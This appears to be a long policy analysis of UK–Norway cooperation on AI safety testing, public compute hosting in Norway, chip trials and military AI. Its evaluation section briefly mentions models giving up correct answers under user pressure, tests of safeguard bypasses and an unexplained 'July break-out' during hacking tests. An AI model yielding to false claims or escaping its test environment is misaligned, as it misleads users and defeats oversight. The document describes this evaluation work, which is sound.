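Since then the government has moved quickly, at least in its planning. By October it had started on a new strategy for AI and AI safety and met specialists to collect ideas (Urke, 2026, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*). On 13 November the Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet announced an expert group on AI and fundamental security interests. The group has eight members and must deliver its recommendations by 1 March 2027 (Teige, 2026, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*). Its leader, Olav Lysne, is a professor at OsloMet and a researcher at SimulaMet,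 which is part of Simula's testing centre. Jørgenrud reported that the group first met on the day of the announcement, and that the government will use its advice in the new AI strategy and in a revised national security strategy.

The group therefore has about three and a half months. UK AISI could help, for instance by briefing the group's members on what the newest models can do in biology and hacking. The promise to exchange knowledge already covers such a briefing, so it would be a good early test of whether the statement works. If the two sides wait for a memorandum, the group will probably have finished before they sign it.

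The recommendations may also affect what AI Norway tests. A group worried about biological weapons and loss of control would recommend very different work from the product advice Ruud wants for municipalities, and 30 million kroner is not much to cover both.

### How an evaluation works and where Norway fits in

Testers start every evaluation by choosing a risk. "Cyberattacks" is too broad to test, so they narrow it to a question, such as whether an AI agent with one employee's stolen password can take over the network of a small public body. They should also decide at this point which result would worry them, because they may be tempted to change that threshold after seeing the results. Norway can suggest risks that matter less to the British. NSM could point to weaknesses in hydropower plants and offshore installations, and only Norwegians are likely to check whether a model misleads people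 about Norwegian welfare rules.

Testers then write tasks that represent the risk. In the network example, they would build realistic copies of office networks, each with a hidden file that the agent can reach only by breaking in. The tasks need to vary in difficulty, because testers can't compare two models using a task that both always pass. Most tasks should also stay secret. Once a task is on the internet, a developer may train the next model on it, perhaps by accident, and that model will then score well from memory.

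Norway can probably contribute most at this stage. Its testers could translate tasks into Northern Sámi and both written forms of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk. They could then check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in those languages as reliably as in English. Northern Sámi would be harder to test because few people speak it, and fewer could also judge an answer about chemistry or hacking.

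Norwegian versions of models also need their own tests, because a British test of the original model would not reveal the effects of further training. The National Library of Norway built a family of models called Borealis by training Google's Gemma-3 further in Norwegian. Simula found that this raised scores on Norwegian health scenarios by up to 22.8 points. But the two largest Borealis models were 3.5 to 5.1 points worse than Gemma-3 at resisting a user who confidently insists on something false.

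Testers next need access to the model, which comes in several grades. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. With a closed model, testers can send questions over the internet like any customer, or the developer can give them a version before release, sometimes without the usual safeguards. Johansson and Wold described testing without safeguards as standard practice, because it lets testers see how capable a model really is. For now, only UK AISI has a realistic chance of getting such versions. Norway could begin with open-weight models and ask developers to include AI Norway when they next renew their terms with the British.

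When testers run a model, they decide what instructions it gets, which tools it can use, how long it can work and how many attempts it has. The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 66% of the time. A success rate therefore means little unless the testers also give the number of attempts.

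AI Norway could run open-weight models on the supercomputer Olivia, the core of the AI Factory that opened in November 2025, according to Sigma2's *KI-fabrikken* (2025). That would keep sensitive Norwegian data in the country. But after the July break-out, no one should run hacking tests on a machine that many researchers share, so AI Norway would need a separate, closed system for them or access to a British one.

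Simula uses an AI model to judge open answers, which are harder to score than whether an agent found a hidden file. Another model plays a user who makes a realistic request, then rephrases, insists and appeals to honesty over several turns. The judge scores the whole exchange, and the testers run each test ten times per model. The extra turns made a big difference, because models often began with a correct answer and then gave it up under pressure. In the most difficult medical cases, where the user confidently made false claims, 85–92% of responses were critical failures.

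AI judges are cheap to run but make mistakes, so Norwegian specialists should mark a sample of the transcripts by hand. If two models each attempt 100 tasks ten times, they produce 2,000 transcripts. A specialist could check 5% of them in only about 17 hours, at ten minutes each.

Testers should report enough detail for someone else to repeat the work, including the exact model version, the settings and the uncertainty. They can leave out the secret tasks and anything that would help an attacker. They should also explain what a score means. Simula's scores run from 0 to 100 and rank models against each other, so even the top model may be unsafe for a hospital. AI Norway's natural role is to turn such results into advice for buyers. If twenty municipalities are considering similar products, Ruud said, one thorough study of a model's weakness could save the other nineteen from repeating the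 work and making a bad purchase.

Nichele, a professor at Østfold University College, warns that an agent built on a safe model is not necessarily safe. An agent's memory, tools and permissions also affect what it does, and agents that behave well alone can amplify each other's mistakes when they work together. Nichele therefore wants AI Norway to study models, agents in use and groups of agents. That is a lot for a small body, so it would be sensible to start with agents in Norwegian public services. This work would be useful in Norway and would also give AI Norway something to offer UK AISI.

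### Why shared methods matter

If UK AISI and AI Norway each tested the same model on their own set of 100 hacking tasks, UK AISI might find a success rate of 30% and AI Norway 38%. That difference alone would not show that Norwegian networks are easier to break into, or that the Norwegian testers got more out of the model.

The results do not support either conclusion. A success rate *p* on *n* tasks has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which measures how much the rate would typically vary if the testers drew new tasks of the same kind. Here it is about 4.6 percentage points for the British result and 4.9 for the Norwegian one. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

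√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.38 × 0.62/100) ≈ 0.067

The 8-point gap is only 1.2 times its standard error of 6.7 points, and statisticians usually want a gap of about twice the standard error before they treat it as real. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +21 points, so the model might be slightly worse at the Norwegian tasks or far better.

More tasks would reduce chance variation. With about 270 tasks at each institute, the same 8-point gap would just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the testers still wouldn't know what caused it. The Norwegian tasks might have been easier, or the Norwegians might have given the agent more time, and adding tasks wouldn't remove either difference. Running each task ten times shows how consistent the model is on those 100 tasks, but they are still only 100 samples of the risk.

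Sharing the tasks would be cheaper. Suppose both institutes run the same 100, and the model succeeds on 28 in both places, on 2 only in Britain, on 10 only in Norway and on 60 in neither. The success rates are still 30% and 38%, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 3.4 points, because differences in difficulty between two sets of tasks no longer add noise. The gap is now probably real. With the same model and tasks, the likely cause is how the institutes ran or scored the tests, which their staff can investigate by going through the 12 tasks where the results differed.

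A practical compromise would be for each institute to use 50 common tasks and 50 national ones. If they got similar results on the common tasks, they would have some reason to take a large gap on the national tasks seriously. Each would also keep its national tasks private, which would limit the damage if one institute had a leak.

### What institutes have already tested together

Other institutes have already run into these problems. The UK belongs to an international network of AI institutes that started work in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Norway was not a founding member, and Narayan and Micaelsen's statement does not mention the network.

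The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint exercise, on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a text. The main lesson was that small differences in method can affect the results.

The second exercise is the best example for Norway to follow. Singapore's institute led it, and the participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five kinds of harm, including privacy breaches, violent crime and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. AI judges and people both scored the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judges both varied with the language and the kind of harm. The participants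 concluded that translations need to fit the local culture and that human scorers need clearer guidelines.

In a third exercise, the network moved on to testing agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those on cyber security. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so they gave less attention to how well the models did.

The network avoided most arguments about access and secrecy by choosing open-weight models for its first two exercises. UK AISI and AI Norway could also use open-weight models. They could repeat part of the multilingual exercise in Norwegian and Northern Sámi, with Simula running the tests and UK AISI checking the method. The UK could also invite Norwegian staff to observe the network's next exercise, unless Norway has joined the network since 2024. This would take UK AISI less time than running a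 separate programme for one small partner.

### What could stop the sharing

The most interesting results, from tests of unreleased models, will be the hardest to share. Developers will normally want these findings kept confidential, at least until release. While they are confidential, UK AISI cannot pass them to Norway. It could ask developers for permission to warn a named allied agency about a serious risk. They might refuse for fear of leaks, and UK AISI has little leverage because they give it access voluntarily. If they withdrew that access, both institutes would have to rely on the developers' own safety reports, which Simula found should not count as independent assurance.

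State secrecy is a separate problem. A finding about how a model helps with a biological weapon may be too dangerous to send by ordinary email, and the AI Norway staff who receive it would need security clearance and secure systems. But Norway's freedom of information law gives the public access to agencies' documents by default, with exemptions for trade secrets and national security, among others. AI Norway should work out which exemption covers British test results before it receives any. Until then, the two sides can share methods and results on open-weight models.

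The difference in size will probably cause the most everyday trouble. UK AISI could easily spend more time teaching AI Norway than learning from it, and AI Norway could use up its few specialists' time on visits and calls. Agreeing on a small programme, such as one contact person on each side and one project a year, would protect both. Unless the Norwegian parliament approves the 30 million kroner, AI Norway would have to take testers from its other work or do without them.

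### Signs of progress

A staff exchange would be the easiest sign of progress to arrange. A Norwegian tester who spent six months at UK AISI would learn more than a delegation could on several visits, and would know who to contact afterwards. An exchange would still be an achievement, since even the UK and Canada have only promised to explore staff exchanges. If possible, a British tester should also spend time at Simula or AI Norway.

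A shared test set would be stronger evidence, because both institutes would have to agree on what to measure and how to score it. They could keep the tasks secret and still announce how many there are, which risks they cover and which languages they are in. Outsiders could then check whether the set grew from year to year and whether anyone used it.

The best sign would be a joint report on at least one named model, with results in English, Norwegian and Northern Sámi and enough detail for a third institute to repeat the work. The two bodies could produce one on an open-weight model by the end of 2027 without a memorandum or any developer's permission.

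## Hosting public computing and trying out new AI chips across the two countries

Hosting would be slower to start than joint testing, and the timing is awkward. On 9 November 2026, three days before he signed the statement, Micaelsen and the energy minister, Terje Aasland, announced plans to control data centre growth in Norway. The same day Statnett, the state-owned operator of Norway's main power grid, stopped reserving grid capacity for new data centres.

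### What the wording allows

According to the Cabinet Office text, the ministers want to enable the "secure and resilient commercial hosting of national compute assets and public workloads". In commercial hosting, a company supplies the building, power, cooling and physical security, and often the servers too. "National compute assets" probably means supercomputers that a state owns or pays for. The ministers did not say whose assets they meant or which country would host them, so the wording fits at least four arrangements.

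| Arrangement | Example | Does data cross the North Sea? |
|---|---|---|
| One state puts its own machine in the other country | A British supercomputer in a Norwegian data centre | Yes |
| A public body rents computing in the other country | A British agency trains a model on chips near Narvik | Yes |
| A public body keeps a spare copy in the other country | A backup of a Norwegian register in Scotland | Yes |
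| Each country hosts at home, using the other's companies | A British company runs Norwegian public workloads in Norway | No |

The last arrangement avoids most of the legal problems. Norway already uses commercial hosting at home for its supercomputer Olivia, which is housed in Lefdal Mine Datacenter, a private data centre in a disused mine on the west coast.

The ministers also left open whether the host must be a British or Norwegian company and what would happen to a British machine if Norway ran short of power.

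### Computing and power in both countries

Britain's main public AI machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, make up the AI Research Resource, which researchers and start-ups can use for free, according to the UK government. In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said the government would spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030 and expand the resource twentyfold. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the first stage cost £250 million and that the business department has just published an initial evaluation of it.

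EPCC (2026), the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, expects a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh to begin service in the first quarter of 2028. Builders have completed the frame of its building, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), but the machine is still being procured.

The twentyfold expansion is the most obvious candidate for hosting abroad. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts (MW). If new chips did five times as much work per unit of electricity, a resource twenty times as large would need about four times today's power. That would be somewhat more than 20 MW, which is a lot for a university site but little for a commercial data centre.

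| | Britain | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Main public AI machines | Isambard-AI, about 5,448 Nvidia chips; Dawn, about 1,024 Intel chips (April 2026) | Olivia, 304 Nvidia chips |
| Data centres already connected | About 2,000 MW | 800 MW |
| Data centres waiting | 75,800 MW | 4,200 MW reserved, 9,100 MW in the queue |
| Peak national demand | 51,500 MW | About 25,000 MW |
| Wait for a new connection | Up to eight years | No new reservations until August 2027 at the latest |

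The British queue has grown fast. Grid companies' offers to large users of all kinds rose from 41,000 to 125,000 MW between November 2024 and June 2025, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Ofgem, the energy regulator, put data centres' share at around 73,000 MW in July 2026. The newer figure in the table is Ofgem's from 7 December, as reported in *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (2026) by Campbell of Foxglove, which campaigns against the large technology companies. Only 8,200 MW of that queue has a connection date by 2030. The figure for connected capacity comes from *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026), and the eight-year wait comes from *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (WiredGov, 2026).

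According to Forsters' *A price for holding power?*, Ofgem wants to discourage speculative projects with a fee of up to £712,500 per MW. At that rate, a 100 MW project would have to commit about £71 million. The proposed threshold is 40 MW, so the fee presumably wouldn't apply to a 10 MW public site, but Ofgem hasn't finalised the fee or the threshold.

The Norwegian power figures come from Statnett, as reported by Tveitdal (2026) in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*. Developers have also made informal enquiries about another 18,000 MW. According to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026), Statnett's pause covers new technical approvals and pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid. Sævold (2026) found in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* that only 6 of the 24 reservations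 due before 1 August 2027 can proceed as normal. Even so, Aasland has told the Storting, Norway's parliament, that up to 900 MW could still connect during the pause.

For now, a British agency can't avoid the queue at home by building a data centre in Norway. It would need space in one that already has power or the necessary approvals.

Electricity prices are harder to compare, because large users pay network charges and taxes as well as the wholesale price, and many have private long-term contracts. As a rough guide, wholesale power in 2024 averaged around £70 per megawatt-hour in Britain and £20 in northern Norway. Prices in southern Norway, which has power cables to Britain and continental Europe, were about twice those in the north.

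### The data centre near Narvik

The best-known candidate site for hosting is at Kvandal, near Narvik in northern Norway. The Norwegian industrial group Aker controlled the site through subsidiaries before its partnership with the British company Nscale, according to a merger filing with the Norwegian competition authority (Konkurransetilsynet, 2025). In July 2025, Aker, Nscale and OpenAI announced "Stargate Norway" there. They planned 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and 230 MW of power, rising to 520 MW, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*.

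OpenAI never signed for the capacity at Stargate Norway. Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent 30,000 chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, still named OpenAI as the customer in September, but Bloomberg's account is more detailed and agrees with Nscale's own. The new chips are due in 2027, and there are more than four times as many of them as in Isambard-AI and Dawn combined.

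The joint venture has also ended. Nscale now manages the project alone (Nscale, 2026), though Aker still has a large indirect interest. Aker and the investor 8090 Industries led Nscale's $2 billion funding round in March (The Next Web, 2026), and Nscale is the second-largest holding in Aker's portfolio, according to a short Tu.no news item from August titled *Bloomberg*. A local company, Nordscale Operations, will run the site. According to Nscale, its Norwegian subsidiary owns 51% of the company and the regional power company Nordkraft owns 49%.

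Nscale says the campus is 230 MW, but much of it is still under construction. Fenstad reported contracts for three buildings totalling 100 MW, due for completion in 2027. In May, Nscale raised $790 million for a further 115 MW, half the planned total, according to Fierce Network's *Nscale bags $790M financing for Norway data center project*.

Growth beyond 230 MW looks difficult. Months before the national pause, Statnett stopped making new reservations for large users north of the Svartisen glacier, an area that includes Narvik. Statnett promised in its *Svarbrev* (2026), a letter to the energy regulator, that customers with existing reservations, about 1,150 MW in all, would keep them. Nscale will probably wait years for the rest of the original 520 MW unless it already has a reservation for that capacity.

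A public body that wanted to use Narvik soon might therefore have to rent from Microsoft, an American company subject to American law. Nscale has other plans in Norway, including a request for 1,000 MW in Helgeland, but these also depend on the grid.

### A hosting decision from start to finish

Suppose a British health agency needs 10 MW of computing to train AI models on medical scans and then run them for hospitals. A company in Norway offers it space.

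The agency should first classify its data. British government information is classified as Official, Secret or Top Secret, and Norway has its own scale for information that matters to national security. Patients' scans would normally count as Official, though they are highly sensitive. Secret material needs accredited sites and cleared staff, so a commercial data centre abroad is a poor first choice for hosting it. The agency should also assess the collection as a whole, because records that look harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when combined.

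Data protection law lets personal data move between the two countries without special transfer clauses, because each recognises the other's protection as adequate. Norway applies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation through the EEA, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The agency would still need a contract that limits what the host may do with the data, and a plan in case either country withdrew its recognition. Security law needs a separate check with NCSC and NSM, because a site that complies with privacy rules may still be easy to sabotage.

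The next question is who may own and operate the site. This can be complicated. Narvik, for example, involves a British company, a Norwegian shareholder, a local operating partner, an American tenant and American chips. The agency should find out who can enter the building, who can log in to the servers and who must approve a sale. It should also keep the encryption keys itself. This protects stored data well but data in use less well, because ordinary chips have to decrypt data to process it.

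Members of the Storting from the Socialist Left Party (SV) proposed a licensing system with openness about data centres' owners and customers, according to the Storting's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)*. A British buyer would welcome knowing who owns a data centre, but naming its customers could reveal where a government keeps its most important systems.

#### Distance, cables and power cuts

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. London is about 2,100 km from Narvik in a straight line, but a realistic cable route might be 3,000 km, which would mean a round trip of 30 milliseconds. Newcastle to Stavanger is about 700 km, so a round trip takes only 7 milliseconds. Equipment along the route adds a little to both times.

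A doctor who waits several seconds for a model to read a scan won't notice an extra 30 milliseconds. Moving training data isn't a problem either, because the agency can send it in advance. At 10 gigabits per second, 100 terabytes of scans would take about 22 hours. But if a hospital's software in London sent 100 queries, one after another, to a database in Narvik, the distance alone would add three seconds, so the software and its database should be in the same country. Chips that train one model together exchange data so often that splitting them between Bristol and Narvik would normally slow training badly.

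Cables matter more for reliability than for speed. The agency should require at least two cable routes that land in different places, then switch one off to test the backup. Naval patrols can lower the risk of sabotage, but ships also break cables by accident with their anchors.

The host could lose power as well. In its June letter, Statnett expected to make extensive use of conditional connection agreements. Protection systems in the north can disconnect some users automatically after a fault, and Statnett can order forced disconnections in a shortage. The agency should ask whether its own site would be among the first disconnected. Training can resume from the last saved copy, so with hourly saves an outage would lose at most an hour's work. Hospitals need a second site, preferably in Britain. If each site were down for 0.1% of the year, about nine hours, both would be down together for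 only about 32 seconds a year. This assumes that the sites fail independently, which they would not if they shared a cable or a software fault.

#### Cost and exit

A steady 10 MW load uses 87,600 megawatt-hours a year, so each £10 difference in the price per megawatt-hour changes the annual bill by £876,000. At the 2024 wholesale gap of about £50, hosting in northern Norway would save the agency around £4.4 million a year.

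The equipment costs far more. If it costs £400 million and lasts five years, that is £80 million a year. The saving on electricity is about 5% of that, before the agency pays for cables, travel and a backup site. If the chips arrive before the site has a power connection, each month they sit idle wastes £6.7 million of their value, which is more than a year's saving. A site with power available now is therefore worth more than one with slightly cheaper power later.

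Finally, the agency's contract should include exit terms that say what happens if the host goes bankrupt, changes owner or loses its licence. Osgjerd and Strøm (2026), in *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld*, reported that economists fear a bubble in data centres built with borrowed money. Nscale took out a $1.4 billion loan in February. A host could also lose its licence, because Norway's planned licensing system would cover existing data centres as well as new ones.

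A notice period of 30 days would be too short, because copying five petabytes of data at 10 gigabits per second would take about 46 days. An administrator could lock the building even if the agency owns the supercomputer inside, so the agency should also have a right to enter and remove its machines.

### Does an allied host strengthen or weaken national control?

The British government wants to work with Norway on computing, but Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* reports that the government also wants to reduce reliance on foreign computing power. Sherman (2026), in *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, likewise argues that Britain needs control of its own compute and that AI partnerships are not enough to build competitive companies. On this view, a machine in Narvik is still foreign computing even if a British company runs it.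 Norway could cut the machine's power in a shortage, and the Oslo statement gives Britain no right to object.

Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, takes the opposite view, though he had a data centre to promote. According to Modern Power Systems, he has called Narvik a launchpad for "Europe's sovereign cloud". Estonia and Ukraine are better evidence for this view. Estonia has an agreement to keep copies of important state registers in Luxembourg, with protection similar to an embassy's. Ukraine moved government data abroad when Russia invaded in 2022, so that missiles could not destroy the only copy.

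These cases support keeping spare copies in an allied country much more than they support keeping the only copy there. If a British tax register existed only in Norway, the government would have less control over it, whereas keeping an encrypted duplicate there would make the register harder to lose. Training runs are somewhere in between, because an interruption is expensive but doesn't stop a public service.

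Britain relies on foreign chips even at domestic sites. Isambard-AI in Bristol runs on American chips, and Britain would depend on Nvidia for replacements wherever it put them. Hosting in Norway adds a dependence on Norwegian law and power.

For anything important, the two governments would probably need a treaty like Estonia's that sets out whether Norwegian authorities could enter the site or seize equipment. A non-binding memorandum could describe protection against entry or seizure but not guarantee it.

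### Should Norway's electricity go to data centres?

Norway has a power surplus today, but it will shrink towards 2030, partly because of data centres, according to *Metode for framskriving av strømforbruk i datasentre* (2026), a note from NVE, the energy directorate. Norway's data centres used less than one terawatt-hour in 2020. DNV, an analysis and certification company, expects them to use 13 terawatt-hours by 2035, according to Teige (2026) in *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*.

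Aasland says it is no longer "desirable or possible" to supply power to every proposed data centre (*New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies*, Norway's News in English, 2026). Teige reported an estimate by the consultancy Menon Economics that extra demand from data centres could raise power prices by 5–11 øre per kilowatt-hour in 2035. That would add 800 to 1,760 kroner a year to the bill of a household that uses 16,000 kilowatt-hours. Critics also point to how few jobs the centres support. The research foundation Fafo found that two of the largest sites for which it had figures each supported only 80 to 220 full-time jobs in operations. In *Nå må vi ta grep om datasentrene*, Breivik (2026) wants the government to use the pause to take firmer control.

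The industry replies that the queue makes demand look much larger than it is. Joining it is free, the head of the trade association Norsk Datasenterindustri told Valle (2026), in *Datasenterindustrien om strømkøen*. DNV expects that over the next ten years developers will complete only about 12% of the projects that have asked for a connection. Strandskog (2026), in *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå*, writing for the employers' organisation NHO, argues that a queue fee and stricter tests of readiness could clear the backlog within months, whereas a licensing system would take years. According to Tu.no's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026), Micaelsen's predecessor, Tung, had also rejected licensing because she thought it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment.

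The length of the queue is weak evidence of a coming shortage, but the 4,200 MW already reserved is more than five times what data centres have connected today. Menon's estimate assumes that power production stays the same. New power stations would reduce the effect, but getting them built is difficult. Five parties, including Labour and the Conservatives, agreed on 3 December to study whether data centres should build or finance new production. Microsoft and the Norwegian developer Bulk Infrastructure warned that such a condition would in practice stop new data centres, because new power takes so long to build. Statkraft, the state power company, thinks long-term contracts could bring forward new production. The Storting is due to consider the agreement on 11 December.

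The most important part of the dispute for the Oslo statement is the term "samfunnsnyttig", meaning useful to society. The government wants to favour such data centres, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (2026). Micaelsen included those that serve Norwegian health data, the tax authority and Altinn (the portal for dealing with public bodies), but excluded cryptocurrency mining. He admitted that the line is hard to draw and plans to present it in autumn 2027. Labour would also consider state ownership of especially useful projects, according to Arbeiderpartiet's *Norge trenger datasentre*.

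Micaelsen hasn't said whether a British health register would be useful to Norwegian society, and his answer will largely decide whether Norway can host British public workloads in new data centres. A 10 MW load would be under 1% of DNV's forecast for 2035, so it would barely affect the power balance, but it could still annoy Norwegian voters if their bills were rising. Britain would have a stronger case if it offered something in return, such as a contract that paid for new power production. Officials could discuss this through the Green Industrial Partnership.

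Higher prices would also make Norway less appealing as a host. At 13 kroner to the pound, Menon's range is about £4 to £8 per megawatt-hour, or roughly £340,000 to £740,000 a year for the health agency.

### Trying out new chips

The ministers listed three stages for new chips and other AI hardware: demonstration, in which a company shows that its chip works on a realistic task; deployment, in which someone relies on it for real work; and commercial adoption, in which customers pay for it because it is worth the money.

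A useful trial would begin with one task and a comparison machine, probably an Nvidia server. Engineers would adapt the software to the new chip, which can take longer than installing the chip, and check that the answers are still as accurate. They would then measure speed and power use together. If the existing chip used 500 watts to produce 1,000 words a second, and the new one used 300 watts to produce 800, the new chip would need 25% less energy per word, but a buyer would need 25% more chips to get the same output. The better buy depends on the prices of chips and power, so it could differ between London and Narvik.

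Small trials can hide reliability problems. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a server with eight chips has a failure about every seven and a half months. A three-month trial of one server would probably have none. A cluster of 5,000 chips would have nearly three failures a day, and its software would have to handle them. A trial therefore needs a second stage with hundreds of chips before any government buys a supercomputer that uses them.

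Companies from both countries could take part. Fractile in London designs chips for running trained models, and Lumai in Oxford builds processors that calculate with light. Arm, the Cambridge chip designer owned mainly by the Japanese group SoftBank, has a graphics-chip team in Trondheim. Norway's best-known chip company, Nordic Semiconductor, makes low-power wireless chips for small devices, so a trial with it would probably involve AI in sensors rather than in data centres. Dolphin Interconnect Solutions in Oslo makes equipment that links processors. The most natural trial would put British chips in a Norwegian data centre and Norwegian chips in devices that a British hospital or grid company could test.

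Most of the public money is British. The UK government promised in 2025 to spend up to £100 million as a "first customer" for British AI hardware that met agreed standards. Its AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 included £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, according to Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026). Over £300 million has since gone to chip start-ups, hardware research and skills, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026). Norway has a national programme that helps public bodies buy products not yet on the market, but no comparable fund for AI chips. Both countries take part in the EU's Chips Joint Undertaking, which funds semiconductor research.

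Neither government can simply reserve a large contract for the other's companies, because both have signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement. The agreement exempts prototypes developed under a research contract, which could cover a first trial but not a later bulk order. A start-up that succeeds in the trial would have to compete with Nvidia on price for that order.

### Where to begin

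The British business department and Micaelsen's ministry could begin with a chip trial, since a few servers would fit in a data centre that already has power. Cambridge has some experience mixing suppliers, having added AMD chips to a machine built with Intel chips. Sigma2, which runs Olivia, could offer a Norwegian site. If the two sides published their measurements, including the failures, other public buyers could use them.

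To test hosting, the two governments should choose a task with no personal data, such as a weather or climate model, and run it on rented Norwegian capacity for a few months. That would test the cables, the contract and the support staff at little risk. A public tender open to sites in either country would be stronger evidence of progress than a joint study.

The licensing rules are more urgent because Micaelsen's officials are deciding what counts as useful to society while the grid pause lasts. The British have until about the summer of 2027 to ask them to include allied public workloads. If that autumn's principles mention only Norwegian services, British hosting in Norway will probably be limited to existing data centres, if it happens at all.

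## Developing and testing military AI together

The British and Norwegian navies already plan to operate a fleet of frigates together, so their AI specialists have more cooperation to build on than the civilian agencies do. In the text published by the Cabinet Office, the ministers asked Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI to look for "AI-enabled defence capabilities" that both countries could develop, test and use. The term could cover anything from weapons to software that orders spare parts. The ministers gave no examples and did not mention human control of weapons.

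### The two organisations

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched Taskforce RAID in June 2026 to get AI tools to the armed forces faster. It has £100 million and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, according to the government's page *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. Its staff are starting with four problems: making sense of intelligence, working out who is transmitting and jamming signals, planning operations, and controlling uncrewed vehicles. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, a letter to everyone in British defence, Healey, Knighton, Pearce and colleagues (2026) described the last as work on "swarms", groups of uncrewed vehicles that act together.

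The taskforce's main advantage is that it can skip some of the usual rules. It has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", according to the launch announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, though the government did not list them. Its first partners include Rowden, a British engineering company that had recently received £25 million from the National Wealth Fund. Knighton promised that RAID would not be "just another piece of window dressing". Coulter reported for the news site Sifted that founders and investors were less sure, because the Ministry of Defence is slow to buy things. Companies can submit ideas through RAID's "Industry Front Door", but this does not lead directly to a contract.

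In its public description of RAID, the ministry gives no staff number and mentions no finished project. Project BOYD, a better-documented British effort to use AI in military planning, belongs to the Royal Air Force, according to the UK Defence Journal.

The Norwegian centre looks much smaller. It is probably the centre for applied AI that the Norwegian Armed Forces announced with ten employees, as Nordic Defence Sector reported. Norway's Cyber Defence runs it at Kjeller, near Oslo, close to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI). The Armed Forces plan to spend at least 1 billion kroner (about £77 million at 13 kroner to the pound) on data and AI over the long-term defence plan, which would be about £6.4 million a year if spread evenly over the twelve years to 2036. The Norwegian government has proposed adding 115 billion kroner to defence spending by 2036, according to its *Government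 to provide additional NOK 115 billion to strengthen Long-term Defence Plan*.

The centre's ten staff are supposed to turn existing knowledge into practical tools for the whole of the Armed Forces, from combat to office administration. That could easily take all their time and leave none for work with the UK. Joint research will therefore depend on FFI, which already works on AI for processing surveillance data, according to its *Sensor and Surveillance Systems*. Nordmo (2026) reported in *79 millioner til forskning på bedre databruk i Forsvaret* that another 79 million kroner is coming for research on how the Armed Forces can use data better. FFI's natural British partner is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which already works with RAID.

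### The Lunna House Agreement

Defence ministers John Healey and Tore O. Sandvik signed the Lunna House Agreement on 4 December 2025, according to Janes. They named it after the Shetland house that served as a headquarters for the Norwegian resistance in the Second World War. Under the agreement, the two navies will operate at least 13 British-built Type 26 frigates, eight British and at least five Norwegian, as an interchangeable fleet. The frigates will hunt Russian submarines between Greenland, Iceland and the UK and help protect undersea cables and pipelines. According to the British announcement, *UK and Norway to operate together to counter Russian undersea threat*, the number of Russian vessels threatening UK waters rose 30% over two years.

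Several parts of the agreement could involve AI. The UK is joining a Norwegian programme to develop motherships, vessels that carry and launch uncrewed systems for hunting mines and other undersea work. The two countries also want to lead NATO's adoption of autonomous systems in the High North. Royal Marines will train in Norway all year round, and the armed forces will hold wargames together. Molinelli (2025) noted in *UK and Norway formalize further agreements in their Defence collaboration* that details of the uncrewed systems were still scarce.

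The frigates could make joint AI work easier. They will be "as identical as possible", with the same technical specifications, according to the Norwegian Government's *Norway and United Kingdom sign framework agreement*. An AI program that works with the sonar and computers on a British ship should work on a Norwegian one with few changes. But that advantage will disappear if each navy starts buying its own software.

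### Where AI could come in

Some of the military AI uses that people associate with this partnership already exist in the UK or Norway, but none of those described below is yet a documented joint project of RAID and the Norwegian centre.

| Use | What already exists | What would be new, and is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | Norwegian soldiers controlled a swarm from an armoured vehicle in Finnmark in 2024 | A swarm of British and Norwegian drones |
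| Linking sensors and uncrewed vehicles | British commandos use the software Cobalt | Norwegian units sharing the same picture |
| Planning | The Royal Air Force is running trials in Project BOYD | Joint plans for frigate patrols |
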